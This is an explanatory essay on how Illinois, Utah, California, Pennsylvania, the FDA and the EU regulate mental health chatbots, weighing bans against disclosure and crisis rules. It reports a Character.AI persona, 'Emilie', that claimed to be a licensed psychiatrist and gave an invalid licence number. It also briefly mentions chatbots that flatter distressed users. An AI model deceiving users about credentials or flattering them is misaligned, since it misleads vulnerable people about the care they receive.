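Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits companies from providing, advertising or otherwise offering "therapy or psychotherapy services" unless a licensed professional conducts them. These are services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

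"Improve" is a broad word, and a chatbot that comforts someone after a job loss might well improve that person's mental health. But the Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and it is unclear whether a conversation counts as self-help material. A company with a general-purpose chatbot can reasonably argue that the Act doesn't apply to it, as long as it never calls the product therapy. That argument is much weaker if the chatbot treats depression.

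The Act also restricts how licensed professionals use AI. They may use it for scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they then review. They may not let it "detect emotions or mental states" or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states could stop an Illinois psychologist from using software like Sword Health's to detect suicidal thoughts in a client's messages between sessions, even though the law is meant to protect patients.

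A trial like Therabot's would also be hard to run under these rules, because the chatbot talks to participants about their symptoms. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited exemption for clinical research.

Utah's main requirement, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), is that a mental health chatbot "clearly and conspicuously disclose" that it is AI and not a human. It must do this before the first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever someone asks.

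The law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist. It applies if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. A company can't avoid the law just by leaving out the word "therapy", and the law might cover some general-purpose chatbots that Nevada's doesn't. It excludes chatbots that only give scripted output, so it probably wouldn't have covered the 2017 version of Woebot.

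Utah also addresses some of the privacy risks that come with memory. Suppliers may not sell users' messages or health information, and they may share health information only in limited cases, for example with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. They also may not choose advertisements based on what a user types, so a woman who writes that she lost her job shouldn't see an advertisement for a loan because of it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

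The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025), which created these rules, also gives a legal advantage to suppliers that keep a suitable safety policy. According to Digital Policy Alert, the main elements of the policy in the bill as introduced were following clinical best practice, involving licensed professionals in reviews, and monitoring for harmful interactions. These measures would help users more than another notice that the chatbot is AI. But Moen describes the policy as a way to earn a defence against legal claims, so it is closer to an incentive than a duty.

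### What became of California's ban

California nearly passed its own ban. SB 903 would have prohibited companies from offering or advertising therapy by companion chatbot, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee adds that the bill would have required therapists to get consent to record sessions with AI and restricted the use of AI in triage and screening.

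LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026. The legislature's two-year session ended in November, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions. Under the bill, software could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a licensed professional would have had to interpret the result. In his veto message, Newsom objected to requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions and invited further work on the subject.

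Both sides have a point. A score can mislead, as it would for the mother whose baby keeps her awake, and someone has to notice when it does. But in a clinic that screens thousands of people, professionals would spend a lot of time approving results that nobody doubts.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians and puts health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law.

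### A chatbot that claimed to have a licence

States can also use laws that long predate chatbots. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create characters for others to talk to. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, labelled as a doctor of psychiatry.

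The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she was licensed in Pennsylvania, the chatbot said she was and gave an invalid licence number. Users had already interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

Pennsylvania alleges that the company is practising medicine without a licence. The state's Medical Practice Act prohibits holding oneself out as a doctor, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. This is a major advantage because it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused someone's illness. The Shapiro Administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, an early order to stop the conduct while the case continues. Fortune (2026) reported that Kentucky had sued the same company in January.

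People have created more than 18 million characters on the site, so the court may have to decide how far the company is responsible for what each character claims. A notice that Emilie is an AI would not fully solve the problem, because a user could accept this and still believe that a medical board had approved the software.

### Companion chatbots and crises

A companion chatbot is, broadly, one that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over time. Moen counts twelve laws on these chatbots in eleven states. The laws require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a protocol for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. They can apply to a chatbot never advertised as therapy, which makes them important for the way most people use chatbots.

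California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires chatbot operators to report how they handle users in distress, according to StateScoop. Newsday reported that users who are minors get a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a chatbot. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) notes that for other users, the company has to disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a "reasonable person" would otherwise be misled. Utah's disclosure requirement does not have this condition.

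A referral protocol is worth having, but recognizing who needs a referral is harder. Someone who writes that she can "finally rest" this weekend hasn't clearly expressed a suicidal thought, and a company might meet the legal requirement with a protocol that would miss her.

Another Californian law, SB 1119, goes further for children. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that it requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm, or by parents on their behalf. Auditors could test long conversations, although a lot depends on how they design the audits. Newsom signed the law in September 2026, a year after vetoing a stricter bill that he feared might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

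### Medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. In November 2025, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorised at that point. Among other things, members discussed what evidence and monitoring a hypothetical chatbot prescribed to adults with depression would need. The committee can only advise, so the meeting created no duties for developers.

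In January 2026, the FDA reissued its guidance on general wellness products. The agency generally does not apply device rules to low-risk products for purposes such as managing stress, but this policy does not cover a product that is claimed to treat an anxiety disorder. As in Nevada and Illinois, a developer who claims less faces fewer rules. The regulatory process is harder for a developer who wants to run trials and say that a chatbot treats depression, and Woebot's founder blamed that process for the closure of its app.

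### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a companion chatbot that manipulates a very ill user into continuing to use it, though only in an extreme case.

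Stricter rules will cover high-risk systems, including medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Many chatbots intended to treat depression would need this assessment in Europe. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and give the organisations that use the system enough information to interpret its output. The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed delaying them until August 2028. A general-purpose chatbot with no medical purpose would not normally be high-risk.

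The Act also contains a right to explanation, but only for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that an organisation bases on certain listed systems, such as software for emergency patient triage. A patient put at the back of the queue by such software might be able to demand an explanation, but a user who wonders why a chatbot asked about her sleep could not.

One of the high-risk rules comes close to requiring cultural sensitivity, because developers' data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting in which people will use the system. The rule should discourage a company from training a chatbot on data from American students and selling it to clinics in rural Poland. But it wouldn't ensure that the chatbot treats two Polish patients differently when one wants her family involved and the other doesn't.

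### Guidance without legal force

In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory against relying on generative AI chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. This is sensible for someone who has a choice, but less useful for someone who has been on a waiting list for months.

The World Health Organization's 2021 principles for AI in health include explainability and inclusiveness. Its 2024 guidance on large models recommends independent audits after release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race or disability. This would improve on most current testing, because a chatbot can do well on average but badly for one group. Neither document is specifically about mental health conversations, and a developer can ignore both without penalty.

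### How the rules compare with the three requirements

| Rules | Explanation | Culture | Context | Crisis response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Clients must learn the purpose of AI used on recorded sessions | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific to AI |
| Utah | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Nothing | Limits on sharing and using messages, but no duty to take them into account | Monitoring for harm, through the safety policy |
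| California's SB 243 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, if users could be misled | Nothing | Reminders every three hours for minors | A protocol for referral to crisis services |
| EU rules for high-risk medical chatbots | Disclosure to users, and information for organisations that use the system | Data suited to the setting | Testing for the intended purpose | General duty to reduce risks |

Utah's law and SB 243 require little explanation beyond telling users that they are talking to a machine. Illinois comes closer to requiring reasons, since a therapist must state in writing what the AI is for, and not just in general terms of use. But this duty applies to recorded or transcribed sessions, and the explanation comes from the therapist rather than the chatbot.

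None of the rules in the table requires a chatbot to fit its replies to a user's culture. Nonalgorithmic reports that California's SB 503, which Newsom signed the same day he vetoed SB 903, requires developers and deployers to identify and reduce specified risks of biased impact. Bias and cultural fit overlap, but a chatbot can treat all groups equally and still suit some of them badly, for example by telling every user to make decisions without their parents.

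None of them explicitly requires testing over long conversations either. This is the most serious gap, because some models behave very differently after a few hundred messages. The three-hour reminder is at least a response to the risks of long use, but it doesn't depend on what the user has written, so a teenager who has spent three hours describing a delusion gets the same message as one who has been writing a story.

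### Do bans protect people?

Supporters of bans can point to the protections that come with a human therapist, such as training and a licence that the state can take away. Users may not notice when a chatbot is harming them, especially if it flatters them. Few chatbots have been tested in a good clinical trial. If a company can't show that its treatment is safe, it seems reasonable to stop the company from selling it to people who are unwell.

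Other motives for these laws are less persuasive. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) reports that Illinois intended its law partly to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that the state's psychologists and family therapists sponsored SB 903. These professionals have an interest in limiting competition, though they may well understand the dangers better than anyone. Opponents have interests too. ATA Action (2026), which represents telehealth companies, opposed SB 903 unless legislators amended it.

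The main argument against bans is that they may remove the wrong chatbots. The developer of a purpose-built chatbot, with crisis protocols and clinicians on staff, has to state what the chatbot is for, which brings it under the law. A general-purpose chatbot can hold the same conversation without its developer claiming any such purpose. If purpose-built chatbots disappear, some of their users will probably move to general-purpose ones, which nobody designed for treatment.

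The shortage of therapists makes this worse. Padilla's office acknowledges in *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas without enough providers. Without a chatbot, many of them would wait a long time for help or get none.

The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Woebot's app closed before the Illinois ban took effect, so what its users did next isn't evidence of the ban's effect. Most people who use chatbots for their mental health already choose general-purpose ones, so a ban on specialised chatbots could displace only a minority of users and would leave most of the risk in place. Researchers could learn more by comparing which chatbots people used in Illinois and in neighbouring states before and after August 2025.

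Rules against false claims are much easier to defend than a ban on the service itself. Users lose nothing when a chatbot is stopped from inventing a medical licence, and a purpose-built chatbot can comply and stay available. A ban would deprive people of help if some chatbots work, as Therabot seems to in the short term when clinicians monitor it. A better law would let purpose-built chatbots operate once they had passed independent tests that included long conversations. It would also apply the same crisis duties to any chatbot that many people use for support, whatever its maker calls it.
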